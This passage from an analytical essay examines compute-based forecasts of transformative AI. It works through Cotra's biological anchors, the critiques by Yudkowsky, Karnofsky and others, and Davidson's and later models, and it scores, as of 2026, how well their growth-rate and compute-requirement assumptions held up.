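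| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | A larger requirement than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Each weight is her probability that the true requirement is roughly what the anchor estimates. She gave a 90% probability that evolution's budget or less would be enough, and an 80% probability that the long-horizon budget or less would be, then divided up the remainder. These are personal judgements, and she says others could reasonably differ.

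Her main reason for the 90% is that AI had already achieved so much with very little computation. Training AlphaStar took less computation than the world's nervous systems perform in one second. If AI developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Evolution also used far larger populations than a designer would need, and its selection was very noisy, since many fit animals die by accident.

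However, AlphaStar had a ready-made game to practise in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions the use of 10^41 FLOP as an upper limit, because a world in which intelligence could evolve may take far more computation to simulate than a video game. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* uses energy to estimate upper limits of 2 × 10^40 FLOP, based on the calories available to animals, and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, based on the energy their brains use. Both are close to Cotra's figure, but the energy animals use doesn't show how much computation it would take to simulate their surroundings.

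### From a requirement to a date

Cotra assumes that the compute needed to train a transformative model halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She chose a slower rate than the 16-month halving that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers because researchers can't measure their progress on a transformative model as directly. She also caps the total reduction by 2100 at a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000 for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10,000 for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

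She assumes that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. She also assumes that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's annual GDP. She bases this limit on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. If a government spent 1% of GDP on AI each year for five years, and a fifth of the total went to the final training run, that run would cost 1% of one year's GDP.

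A simplified calculation shows how these assumptions lead to a date near 2050. It starts with a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, about the median of her distribution, and from 2025 applies the rate and limit for the medium-horizon anchor. It assumes that GDP is $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the largest run | Available compute | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
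| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 6 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^20 | $510 billion | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 10^32 FLOP |

The two lines cross in about 2048. In Cotra's version, growth slows gradually as it approaches each limit instead of stopping suddenly, and the median is somewhat later. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) lists her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. The probability doesn't reach 90% this century, partly because she assumes that if every anchor is too low, transformative AI won't arrive before 2100.

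She rounds the median to 2050. She thinks the probabilities for early years are too high, since regulation or some unexpected obstacle could delay a project that has enough compute. Those for later years are probably too low, because by then researchers may have found approaches other than scaling up 2020 methods. After varying her assumptions, she considers medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

### Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude

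If the requirement is 12 orders of magnitude above the available compute and effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the gap closes after 12/log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | True gap of 9 orders | True gap of 12 orders | True gap of 15 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 16.2 years | 21.6 years | 27.0 years |
| 10.7-fold | 8.7 years | 11.7 years | 14.6 years |

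An error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by 5.4 years at an annual growth factor of 3.6, and by 2.9 years at a factor of 10.7. Switching from the slower rate to the faster one moves it by almost ten years. A thousandfold error about the brain can therefore matter less than a roughly threefold error in the growth rate. Even the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors take only 12.6 years to cover at the faster rate, compared with 23.4 at the slower one.

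The median of Cotra's distribution is roughly twelve orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's training run, so the toy calculation, starting in 2020, gives dates of about 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median date is later because her projected growth slows. In her projection, compute for the largest run rises about fivefold a year until 2025, then a little less than twofold a year until the early 2040s. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, and compute rises by about a third each year. Better methods add to this growth until they reach their limits too.

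When growth is slow, an error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date by much more. At growth of a third a year, with no further gains from methods, three orders of magnitude take more than 20 years to cross, so choosing the long-horizon anchor over the medium one in Cotra's model gives a far later date than the toy calculation would suggest.

### Is the date an upper bound?

Training one enormous model by trial and error is a wasteful way to produce AI, and people will probably find cheaper ways. Epoch AI says the year this method becomes affordable could therefore serve as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives. In the notation of the first section, the requirement R(K) can't rise as knowledge accumulates, so the requirement in any later year is at most R(K(2020)).

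That ceiling is useful only if R(K(2020)) is finite. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tells an imaginary speaker for Open Philanthropy that the method behind the estimate probably wouldn't produce human-level intelligence at all. He expects the first successful design to be so different that the estimated quantities may not apply to it, for example because an important part of it might not be a neural network. He thinks Moravec made the same mistake by assuming that people with a certain amount of computing power could build a mind with it.

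Yudkowsky also said that Cotra's dates were predictably too late, and the imaginary speaker objects that he can't claim this while doubting that her method would work. If something like her method would work, the date is an upper bound, and it is probably too late because methods that need less compute will come first. If the method could fail, or need vastly more compute, the date isn't an upper bound, and nobody can call it predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some merit. He revises his position to two separate claims, that the biological estimate is very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, and that he independently believes the dates are too late.

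The revision removes the inconsistency, but the claim that the dates are too late now needs its own support. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes one argument that Yudkowsky offers with some embarrassment, since it is partly biological. Evolution finds good designs by blind chance, while a child learns intelligently and gets as much as it can from each experience. Yudkowsky expects new methods to make training less like evolution and more like childhood. On Cotra's figures, the two are 17 orders of magnitude apart in compute, so a small step towards childhood could save an enormous amount, though the argument doesn't show how fast training will change.

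In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, accepts most of the criticism of Cotra's model but defends using it to bound timelines. He thinks it unlikely that anybody will produce transformative AI with one giant training run. He expects narrow systems to earn money, attract data and attention, and gradually take over broader work until they can automate enough of science. He also agrees that computing power is probably not the only obstacle, since somebody has to arrange for a model to practise the important tasks a huge number of times. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out influences that people can already name and that will almost certainly matter, so he doesn't use it to find the most likely year.

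He uses it to judge which probabilities are reasonable. On Cotra's projections, people will be able to afford extremely large training runs by 2060, and they will also have had 40 years to work on everything else. He puts the chance of transformative AI at no less than 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. For 2060, he would struggle to understand an estimate below 25% or above 75%.

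Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, also from 2021. He didn't believe the exact GPT design would produce transformative AI, but he thought something not too different had a good chance. He therefore treated having enough compute for the brute-force method, plus decades for new ideas, as something of a soft upper bound on the timeline. They disagreed mainly about whether a method close to those of 2020 would work at a large enough scale, which nobody could test in 2021.

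Karnofsky's version is more plausible than a bound based on compute alone, because it allows decades for whatever is missing. But that makes it partly a forecast of research, and we can't infer from the amount of affordable compute how much people will discover in 40 years. The bound also depends heavily on the 10% probability that Cotra gives to "none of these". If somebody with Yudkowsky's doubts raised it to 50% and changed nothing else, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 would fall from 78% to about 43%, and the median date would no longer fall this century. Cotra wrote that she couldn't see how anybody would defend giving "none of these" such a high probability.

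Accepting the upper limit also leaves open how likely the lower compute requirements are. Suppose a forecaster trusts only the evolution anchor, as a loose upper limit, and spreads 85% of the probability evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP. Each order of magnitude gets 5%, and the cumulative probability reaches one half at 10^34, close to Cotra's median. But this forecaster gives 25% to requirements below 10^29, while Cotra gives only 5% to the lifetime anchor, which has a median of 10^28. Compared with this crude method, Cotra's detailed work on brains and horizons therefore changes the median little but changes the chance of an early arrival a lot.

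### AI that speeds up its own development

In Cotra's model, AI doesn't affect the growth of computing power or the progress of research before somebody trains the transformative model. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, which Epoch AI turned into an interactive model, dropped this assumption. Davidson still took the compute requirement largely from biological anchors, with a central estimate of about 10^36 FLOP for AI that can do every cognitive task people do at work. But he added a lower requirement, with a central estimate 10,000 times smaller, for AI that can do the easiest fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value.

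Between those two levels, AI starts to contribute to its own progress. As the largest training runs grow, AI can do more kinds of work. Companies earn more from it, so they buy more chips and hire more researchers. AI also does a growing share of the research into better chips and methods, which raises effective compute further. The tasks that AI can't yet do slow this process, and the forecast represents this with the kind of formula that economists use for labour and capital. In the condition A(t) ≥ R(K(t)), both the supply of compute and the growth of knowledge now depend on how capable AI is.

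If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about seven years. If feedback raises the average growth to 20-fold a year, it takes about three years, which was also Davidson's central estimate for the time between the two levels. The model needs many assumptions about an economy that has never existed. One reviewer compared the project to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, but thought it valuable as a baseline to argue with and check against events.

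The compute requirement is only one of several inputs that affect a forecast's early dates. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, its author centred the requirement on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods, and had given a 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030. A commenter noted that an aggressive run of Davidson's model, centred on 10^31 FLOP, gave about 28%. The commenter doubted that a tenfold difference in the requirement explained much of the gap, though the two forecasts' definitions of transformative AI may also have differed.

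### Deriving the requirement from text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, estimates the requirement without relying on biology. It starts with a written task, such as producing a scientific paper. If an expert couldn't tell a model's papers from those of human scientists, the model could presumably do the thinking that goes into them. So the compute needed to train such a model should be an upper limit on the compute needed to automate the task. The requirement may be lower, because a system could do good science without writing exactly as people do.

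The link to compute comes from the formula for a language model's loss, given in the section on older methods. The loss above E is avoidable, and it measures how far the model's predictions differ from real text. It is also the amount of evidence that a perfect judge, who knows exactly how people and the model write, gains on average from each token about which of them produced the text.

Some invented round figures show how the calculation works:

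1. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has an avoidable loss of 0.2 per token, and each halving of this loss takes 100 times more compute.
2. A judge who wants odds of nine to one needs evidence of ln 9, or about 2.2. At 0.2 per token, a perfect judge needs 11 tokens.
3. A human expert is less perceptive and needs, say, 50 times as much text, or about 550 tokens.
4. To pass as human for a whole paper of 10,000 tokens, the model's avoidable loss must fall by a factor of about 18, to 0.011.
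5. That takes 4.2 halvings, which raises the training compute to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

The result is very sensitive to how much text the human judge needs. If an expert needs only ten times as much as a perfect judge, the requirement rises to about 10^37 FLOP. The result is also sensitive to E, which researchers can only estimate by fitting curves to models with a much larger loss. The example targets an avoidable loss of 0.011, so an error of 0.01 in E would be almost as large as the target.

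This approach still has Cotra's horizon problem. A finished paper reports only part of a scientist's work over the preceding year. A model could learn to write convincing papers from published ones without seeing the failed experiments, and it might not have learned to do the research. Cotra's choice of H was supposed to address this kind of uncertainty. The approach also assumes the scaling behaviour of particular networks, so its compute requirement applies to the methods of its time, and a forecaster has to add algorithmic progress separately.

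### Measuring AI at work

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo maintains with Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, starts from what current AI systems can do. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The modellers estimate how much effective compute this milestone needs, then project how effective compute will grow, with feedback from AI research as in Davidson's model.

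The modellers first derived the requirement from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They estimated how the horizon lengthens as effective compute grows, chose the horizon an automated coder would need, and calculated the corresponding effective compute. They later saw two serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. People also disagree about how much the horizon's growth will accelerate, and different answers lead to very different dates.

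Since August 2026 the model has also used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the modellers track the uplift minus 1. In the simplest version, this excess doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level expected of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's central inputs are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

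The starting value is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower limit for today's uplift is 1.04, from a METR study. METR thinks that result is too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With an uplift of 1.04, the excess over 1 is only 0.04, which needs almost nine doublings to reach 19 and lengthens the wait to 44 months. Kokotajlo's doubling time relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration would distort the growth rate less than the level, but an increasing one would make the growth rate wrong too.

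In the full model, the modellers set today's uplift and its growth rate rather than the uplift at the milestone. These two values determine how the difficulty of coding tasks is spread over levels of capability, and from that spread the modellers work out the effective compute at which AI can do all the tasks. Uplift also grows faster as AI takes over more of the work. The August version allows for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better methods, which makes very sudden acceleration less likely.

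The other new source is revenue. So far, the leading AI company's yearly revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in the model each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points. The modellers guess how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder, then calculate the effective compute at which revenue would reach that level. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

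The modellers combine the three estimates and give most weight to uplift, because they are less uncertain about its value at the milestone. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he takes as some reason for more confidence. But he guessed the inputs to each method himself, and the modellers acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that fitted their existing beliefs.

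## How past compute-based forecasts have fared

More than five years after Cotra chose her inputs, Scott Alexander (2026) reviews them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks she got most of the hard parts right, including that AI would improve mainly because companies built giant data centres, but he no longer finds her median date of about 2050 plausible. He explains what went wrong using figures from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements.

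### A report card on the inputs

Each number in the table is the factor by which an input grows in a year.

| Input | Forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 (Cotra, from 2025), 1.9 (Davidson) | about 2.5 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3 (Cotra) | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | left out | rising |
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
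| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 3.6 forecast in the last row is Alexander's total for both forecasters, and dividing it by 1.3 leaves 2.8 for physical compute. Cotra's rates in the first two rows multiply to less than 2.8 because she expected much faster growth before 2025. Crox himself puts the growth in Davidson's original model at only about 2.5-fold a year and Epoch AI's total at about 12-fold, so the mismatch may be larger than the table shows.

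The forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year from hardware, spending and better methods combined. Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone is also 3.6-fold a year. Growth from hardware and spending therefore matched what the forecasters had expected from all three sources, and better methods added about another factor of three each year, bringing the total to 10.7-fold. Over five years, 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies effective compute by about 600, and 10.7-fold growth by about 140,000.

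Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest comes from physical compute, but a single yearly growth rate misrepresents Cotra's forecast of it. She projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest published estimates for that year are around 5 × 10^26. She expected growth to slow after that to a little less than twofold a year because spending would rise more slowly, and that part of her forecast mostly can't be checked yet.

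She also forecast prices well. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) says that the cost of a given amount of computing power has fallen by around 30% a year over the past decade, slightly faster than she assumed. However, the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026 because demand had outgrown supply. A steady price trend could not have predicted that rise.

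### Why the algorithmic rate was so low

Cotra said she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. Their study also reported that the running time of programs for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months for two decades on fixed hardware. Christiano, who was familiar with MIRI's survey of six fields, thought the survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

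She then chose slower rates than most of this evidence suggested, partly because researchers can't measure progress on a transformative model directly. She also thought such a model might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She added that some readers would reasonably adjust the rates upward instead.

Her source's figure distorted the forecast more than her caution did. A halving time of 16 months is growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Had she used that figure unchanged, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years to close instead of nearly 22. With growth of 3.0-fold a year and the same assumptions about physical compute, it would have taken 13.

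Alexander blames the choice of task. By 2019 it was fairly easy to match a classifier from 2012, and researchers had already found the simple improvements, while frontier models still had much room to improve. That fits the finding that gains from better methods can grow with scale. But it also means that the 3.0 in the table, like Cotra's 1.3, is not a constant. If some of the measured progress came from methods that only look better because models are now larger, the rate for a fixed task could be much lower. At 1.5 instead of 3.0, the total would be 5.4-fold a year and the gap would take about 16 years to close.

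A less charitable explanation is that Cotra's conclusion had to sound respectable. One commenter on the review suggested that if she had set the rate of algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date near mid-century. As evidence, the commenter noted that in 2022, when she moved her median to about 2040, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander answered that she had little freedom, since hardly anyone else had measured algorithmic progress in AI.

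Neither of them can prove much. Cotra had wide discretion over her other inputs, such as the weights on the anchors, and a forecaster can unknowingly choose values that give a respectable answer. But she described her doubts about the input that turned out to be wrong, which helped other people find the mistake.

### How the corrected date came to be 2030

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's calculation in fact needed another change as well. He started from a version of the model that predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040:

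- With faster growth in compute and methods, the date moved to late 2034.
- With a lower compute requirement and the original growth rates, it moved to 2032.
- With both changes, it moved to late 2028.

Crox then allowed for growth to slow as training runs become too expensive. His average across optimistic and pessimistic cases was 2030, so the faster growth that Epoch AI measured explains only about half of the change in the date.

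The other half comes from cutting the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, measured by the methods of 2022. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had about 10^27 effective FLOP and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, weighted by economic value. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% of tasks would take six orders of magnitude, based partly on how animal behaviour changes with brain size. Starting from 2.5% instead of 1% leaves a little more than five orders of magnitude.

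Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data, and he considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. The six orders of magnitude are even harder to check, because nobody has seen an AI that can do half the tasks, let alone all of them. The new requirement may be better than the old one, but it's still a guess.

Forecasts of growth rates can be checked every year, but a forecast of how much compute transformative AI requires can so far be tested only by finding that a certain amount was not enough. If methods have tripled in efficiency each year since 2020, the largest training run of 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP using 2020 methods. That is ten times the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, and nobody has produced transformative AI, so her decision to give that anchor only 5% of the weight looks sensible. Her short-horizon anchor, with a median of 10^31 FLOP, is still untested.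 The largest runs will pass that level in about 2027 if effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year.

Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already failed, because METR's measurements show that AI systems can do most tasks that take a person seconds, yet are not AGI. But METR's time horizon describes the tasks that a finished model can do, while Cotra's describes the examples it trains on. Training on short examples could in principle produce a model that works for days. A model trained mainly on short examples with about 10^31 effective FLOP would refute the short-horizon anchor if it still wasn't transformative.

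Researchers could also test the reasoning behind the anchors without waiting for AGI. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), an AI researcher who defends Cotra's approach says it depends on the strange claim that human designs lag behind nature's by about the same factor in different fields. The support for that claim is a short document with a few comparisons. The researcher suggests choosing the quantities to compare in advance, adding more machines and animals, and repeating the comparison for the technology of 1950 and 2000. If the factor varied wildly, researchers would have little reason to apply it to brains.

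Alexander adds that a date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", but opinion about AI changes too quickly to confirm a forecast. In October 2025, Karpathy, who had re-created the digit reader of 1989, called AI agents "slop" and said that making them work would take a decade. Two months later he wrote that such tools were shaking his profession like an earthquake. During those months Wiblin was preparing a video about why experts' timelines had become longer, and by the time he published it they were getting shorter again.

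Cotra's model has also influenced current opinion. Kokotajlo recalls replacing each input in her spreadsheet with the value he believed and getting a median of around 2030. He has since influenced many other forecasters. If a corrected version of her model matches their forecasts, that is partly because the model helped shape them.

### Did a flawed method get lucky?

Alexander can't tell whether Cotra's anchors worked as intended or she was lucky. One critic of his review thinks he is far too generous. Suppose someone estimates the number of car dealerships in a country by multiplying five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, so the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one of the five inputs has no connection with the answer, careful work on the other four won't make the estimate reliable.

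The critic's main example is the evolution anchor. More than 90% of the operations it counts take place in nematode worms, and the critic sees no reason why the number of worms should affect how hard it is to build a mind. Alexander had argued that such oddities do little harm because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast date. The critic compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the second coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister would still be unwise to trust the central estimate.

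That is a good answer to the argument about cancelling, but it doesn't show that the middle anchor is wrong, since that anchor is based on the brain rather than on worms. Cotra also used evolution's total mainly as a generous upper limit. If most of the worms' computation was irrelevant to intelligence, the limit is higher than it needs to be, but it is still a valid upper limit.

The dispute about what sped AI up is harder to settle. The critic attributes much of the recent progress to reasoning models, which use far more compute on each answer. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. On this view, the progress Cotra expected from larger training runs came from a new way of using compute, and her model focused on the wrong quantity.

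Others replied that thinking longer quickly becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training. Developers had also used very little compute for this kind of training before, so the first gains took unusually little compute. If reasoning was worth about ten times more training compute, as one estimate suggests, it covers one of Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude. A gain of that size would be very surprising in any one year but only slightly surprising over a decade.

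The AI researcher who defended Cotra's approach instead attributes her late date to the omission of AI that speeds up AI research. Davidson's model added this feedback, which Alexander says moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But Alexander notes that the feedback has barely begun to have an effect, so it can't explain why effective compute grew so fast between 2020 and 2025. It may still prove the more serious omission if AI systems come to do most of the research.

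### Scoring the critics

Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model did little more than assume Moore's law would continue. In his view, enough decades of cheaper chips make even a wasteful method such as repeating evolution affordable, and the rest of the report adds little. So far, the price of computing has mattered less than he expected. By Crox's figures, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 1.35 to 1.6 a year and higher spending about 2.5. If AGI arrives around 2030, a slower fall in chip prices will hardly have affected the date. His criticism applies much better to the later part of the forecast, where spending can no longer grow faster than the economy and Cotra's probabilities depend on decades of better chips and methods.

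He was more successful with an aside about Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the input with the largest error. He noticed that the forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong parts of the problem. He took this as a reason to trust her numbers less, but didn't say whether they were too high or too low.

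Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra treated the compute requirement as a probability distribution but used fixed numbers for how fast prices would fall and methods would improve. He concluded that her model was overconfident. He also expected methods to improve faster than she had, though he had two more years of data.

The forecast date depends heavily on the fixed growth rates. With a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 2020, assuming growth of 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold brings the date forward by a decade, even if the assumptions about brains stay the same. Cotra's published range for the median, 2040 to 2080, came from varying her assumptions by hand, and it excludes the dates that most people in the field now discuss. Hobbhahn has the best record of the critics, because the measured rate of improvement in methods lies far outside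 the narrow range that Cotra allowed, which is clear without knowing when AGI will come.

Yudkowsky's claims are harder to score. He expected researchers to find an approach so different from deep learning that Cotra's quantities would no longer apply, just as no amount of money could buy a working aeroplane in 1900 but a modest sum could in 1920. Davidson, by contrast, assumed in his model that developers would reach AGI by improving and enlarging existing methods, according to Open Philanthropy's summary.

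Alexander judges that no such change had happened by February 2026. He finds only two bends in the long-run trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He doesn't think the second is big enough to be the kind of break Yudkowsky predicted, but the critic of his review thinks it is. They disagree partly because Yudkowsky never said how large the change had to be, and a prediction of a new paradigm is easy to defend if any important invention counts as one.

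Yudkowsky also said that the dates were too late. Alexander gives him credit for this, since AI could arrive before 2050 either because deep learning worked quickly or because somebody replaced it, and the first now looks likely. The critic goes further and concludes that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky right. But Yudkowsky declined to give a date, so he took less risk than Cotra, and nobody can compare his accuracy with that of her median. He deserves provisional credit for the direction, as long as AGI still looks likely to arrive well before 2050.

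### The GPT design after GPT-4

Yudkowsky made one guess in 2021 that seemed easy to test. He guessed that the exact GPT design would level off at about the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have.

Systems descended from GPT-3 have clearly improved beyond its level. By mid-2026, according to Wiblin, the best of them often completed software tasks that take a skilled person 12 to 24 hours, and one of OpenAI's models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since September 2024 has been two to three times faster than in the two years before, although other readings of the data show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index from November 2026, which may change that comparison. Under any of these readings, AI in late 2025 was advancing at least as fast as ever.

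Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that this line of research would soon stop producing improvements. But he specified the training techniques of 2021, and developers have since added an important one. They let a model make many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and reinforce whatever led to success. The acceleration began with the models trained this way, and their largest gains have been in programming, where answers are easy to check. Wiblin saw no better explanation for the improvement of late 2025 than more compute, more data and more of this training.

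His explanation supports both sides. The network is still broadly the one Yudkowsky had in mind, and it turned out to be capable of much more. But it may have needed the new training to get there, in which case the old training method really was approaching a limit. The small increase in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is weak evidence for this, since a company that expected another hundredfold increase to be worthwhile might have tried it. However, companies would also switch to the new training if the old kind still worked but cost more. Yudkowsky's guess, taken literally, is still unresolved, but the practical conclusion one might have drawn from it, that GPT-style models would not lead to powerful AI, has fared badly.

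### Always thirty years away

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky also cited a quip by the writer Charles Platt that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. Cotra's 2020 report fits the pattern, with a median of about 2050. The implied accusation is that thirty years suits forecasters because it is near enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to hold them to account.

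The compute-based forecasts in earlier sections don't fit so well.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, human equivalence for a million dollars | 1976 | about 1986 | 10 |
| Moravec, brain-scale computing for $1,000 | 1988 | 2030 | 42 |
| Kurzweil, brain-scale computing for $1,000 | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2020 | about 2050 | 30 |
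| Davidson, AGI | 2023 | 2043 | 20 |
| Crox, full automation of the economy | 2025 | 2030 | 5 |

Six forecasts are too few to settle the question, and the first three are about the hardware for human-level AI rather than the AI itself. A fair test would need a large collection of forecasts, gathered without regard to whether they support the quip, because people who know the quip tend to remember the thirty-year forecasts.

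A better check is to follow one forecaster over time. If the quip were true, each forecaster's predicted date would get a year later every year. Instead, Cotra's moved from about 2050 to 2040 in two years, and Kokotajlo's has recently moved closer too. Forecasters may still be following fashion, but the fashion has shifted toward earlier dates. Alexander mentions that critics accuse forecasters both of placing AGI too far away for anyone to check and of placing it early enough that they will live to see it. These accusations can't both be right about the same forecast, and neither is a reason to expect AGI in any particular decade.

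A median AGI forecast of thirty years away could also lead to sensible decisions. Yudkowsky argues in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's belief in 2020 that AGI was about that far off determined what it funded and kept better forecasts from getting attention. The researcher who defended Cotra's approach agrees that the organisation's view was roughly thirty years, but thinks it made little difference to grants for technical research, because people preferred to prepare for AGI arriving early, when they would have more influence. Open Philanthropy acted on a modest chance of AGI within two decades when almost everybody else ignored the possibility, which looks like a good decision even if the median was too late.

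### Where the forecasts stand

Alexander says current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The AI Futures Project is near the early end. Its first update of 2026 reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His central inputs for the August version of the model, 21 months of further growth in coding uplift, give almost the same date. If today's uplift is as low as his rough lower limit, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

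The table uses Crox's numbers to estimate how much of the wider spread comes from growth in compute and methods, and how much from the requirement. It starts with 10^27 effective FLOP at the end of 2024 and leaves out any help from AI research. It compares his central requirement with his pessimistic one, and Epoch AI's growth rate with the slowest rate he considers, in which compute and methods each improve 1.5-fold a year.

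| Effective FLOP required | Growth of 10.7-fold a year | Growth of 2.25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^32 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 10^35 | 2032 | 2047 |

Raising the requirement by a factor of 500 delays the date by less than three years at the faster growth rate and by almost eight at the slower one. Switching from fast growth to slow delays it by 10 or 15 years. Two forecasters who disagree only about how long the present growth can last may therefore differ by as much as the whole range Alexander describes. Crox thought compute could keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, because the largest projects would by then cost hundreds of billions of dollars each, so his central case has growth slowing gradually from 2025.

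The requirement matters most for people who expect AGI much later than the 2040s. Alexander says they mostly think current methods will not lead to AGI. In the notation of the first section, this means R(K) is infinite for present knowledge, so no growth rate can produce a date.

Some of the spread arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. An automated coder only has to be better at programming than a company's engineers, while Crox's date is for AI that can do every job people did in 2020. Wiblin thinks the size of the gap between these milestones is one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. METR's tasks are clearly specified, and nearly all are in software, where AI is strongest. Even there, METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third,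 and never succeeds at the rest. Researchers have also put AI systems in charge of simulated vending machines, a real shop and a café, where they have to deal with staff, suppliers and paperwork. The systems still struggle, and nobody knows whether they need ten times more effective compute to do this work or a million times more.

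## What compute forecasts leave out: how compute is used, how much can be supplied, and the cost per task

Cotra, Davidson and Crox all asked when somebody could afford a large enough training run. The question makes most sense if more training compute reliably gives a better model. For years it did. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, although it was better at coding, search and many other useful tasks.

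### A smaller training run and a better model

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to make it more useful. Since 2024, post-training has included a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Before then, most developers spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training.

Epoch AI illustrates the change with round figures. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, a model using the new techniques would match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

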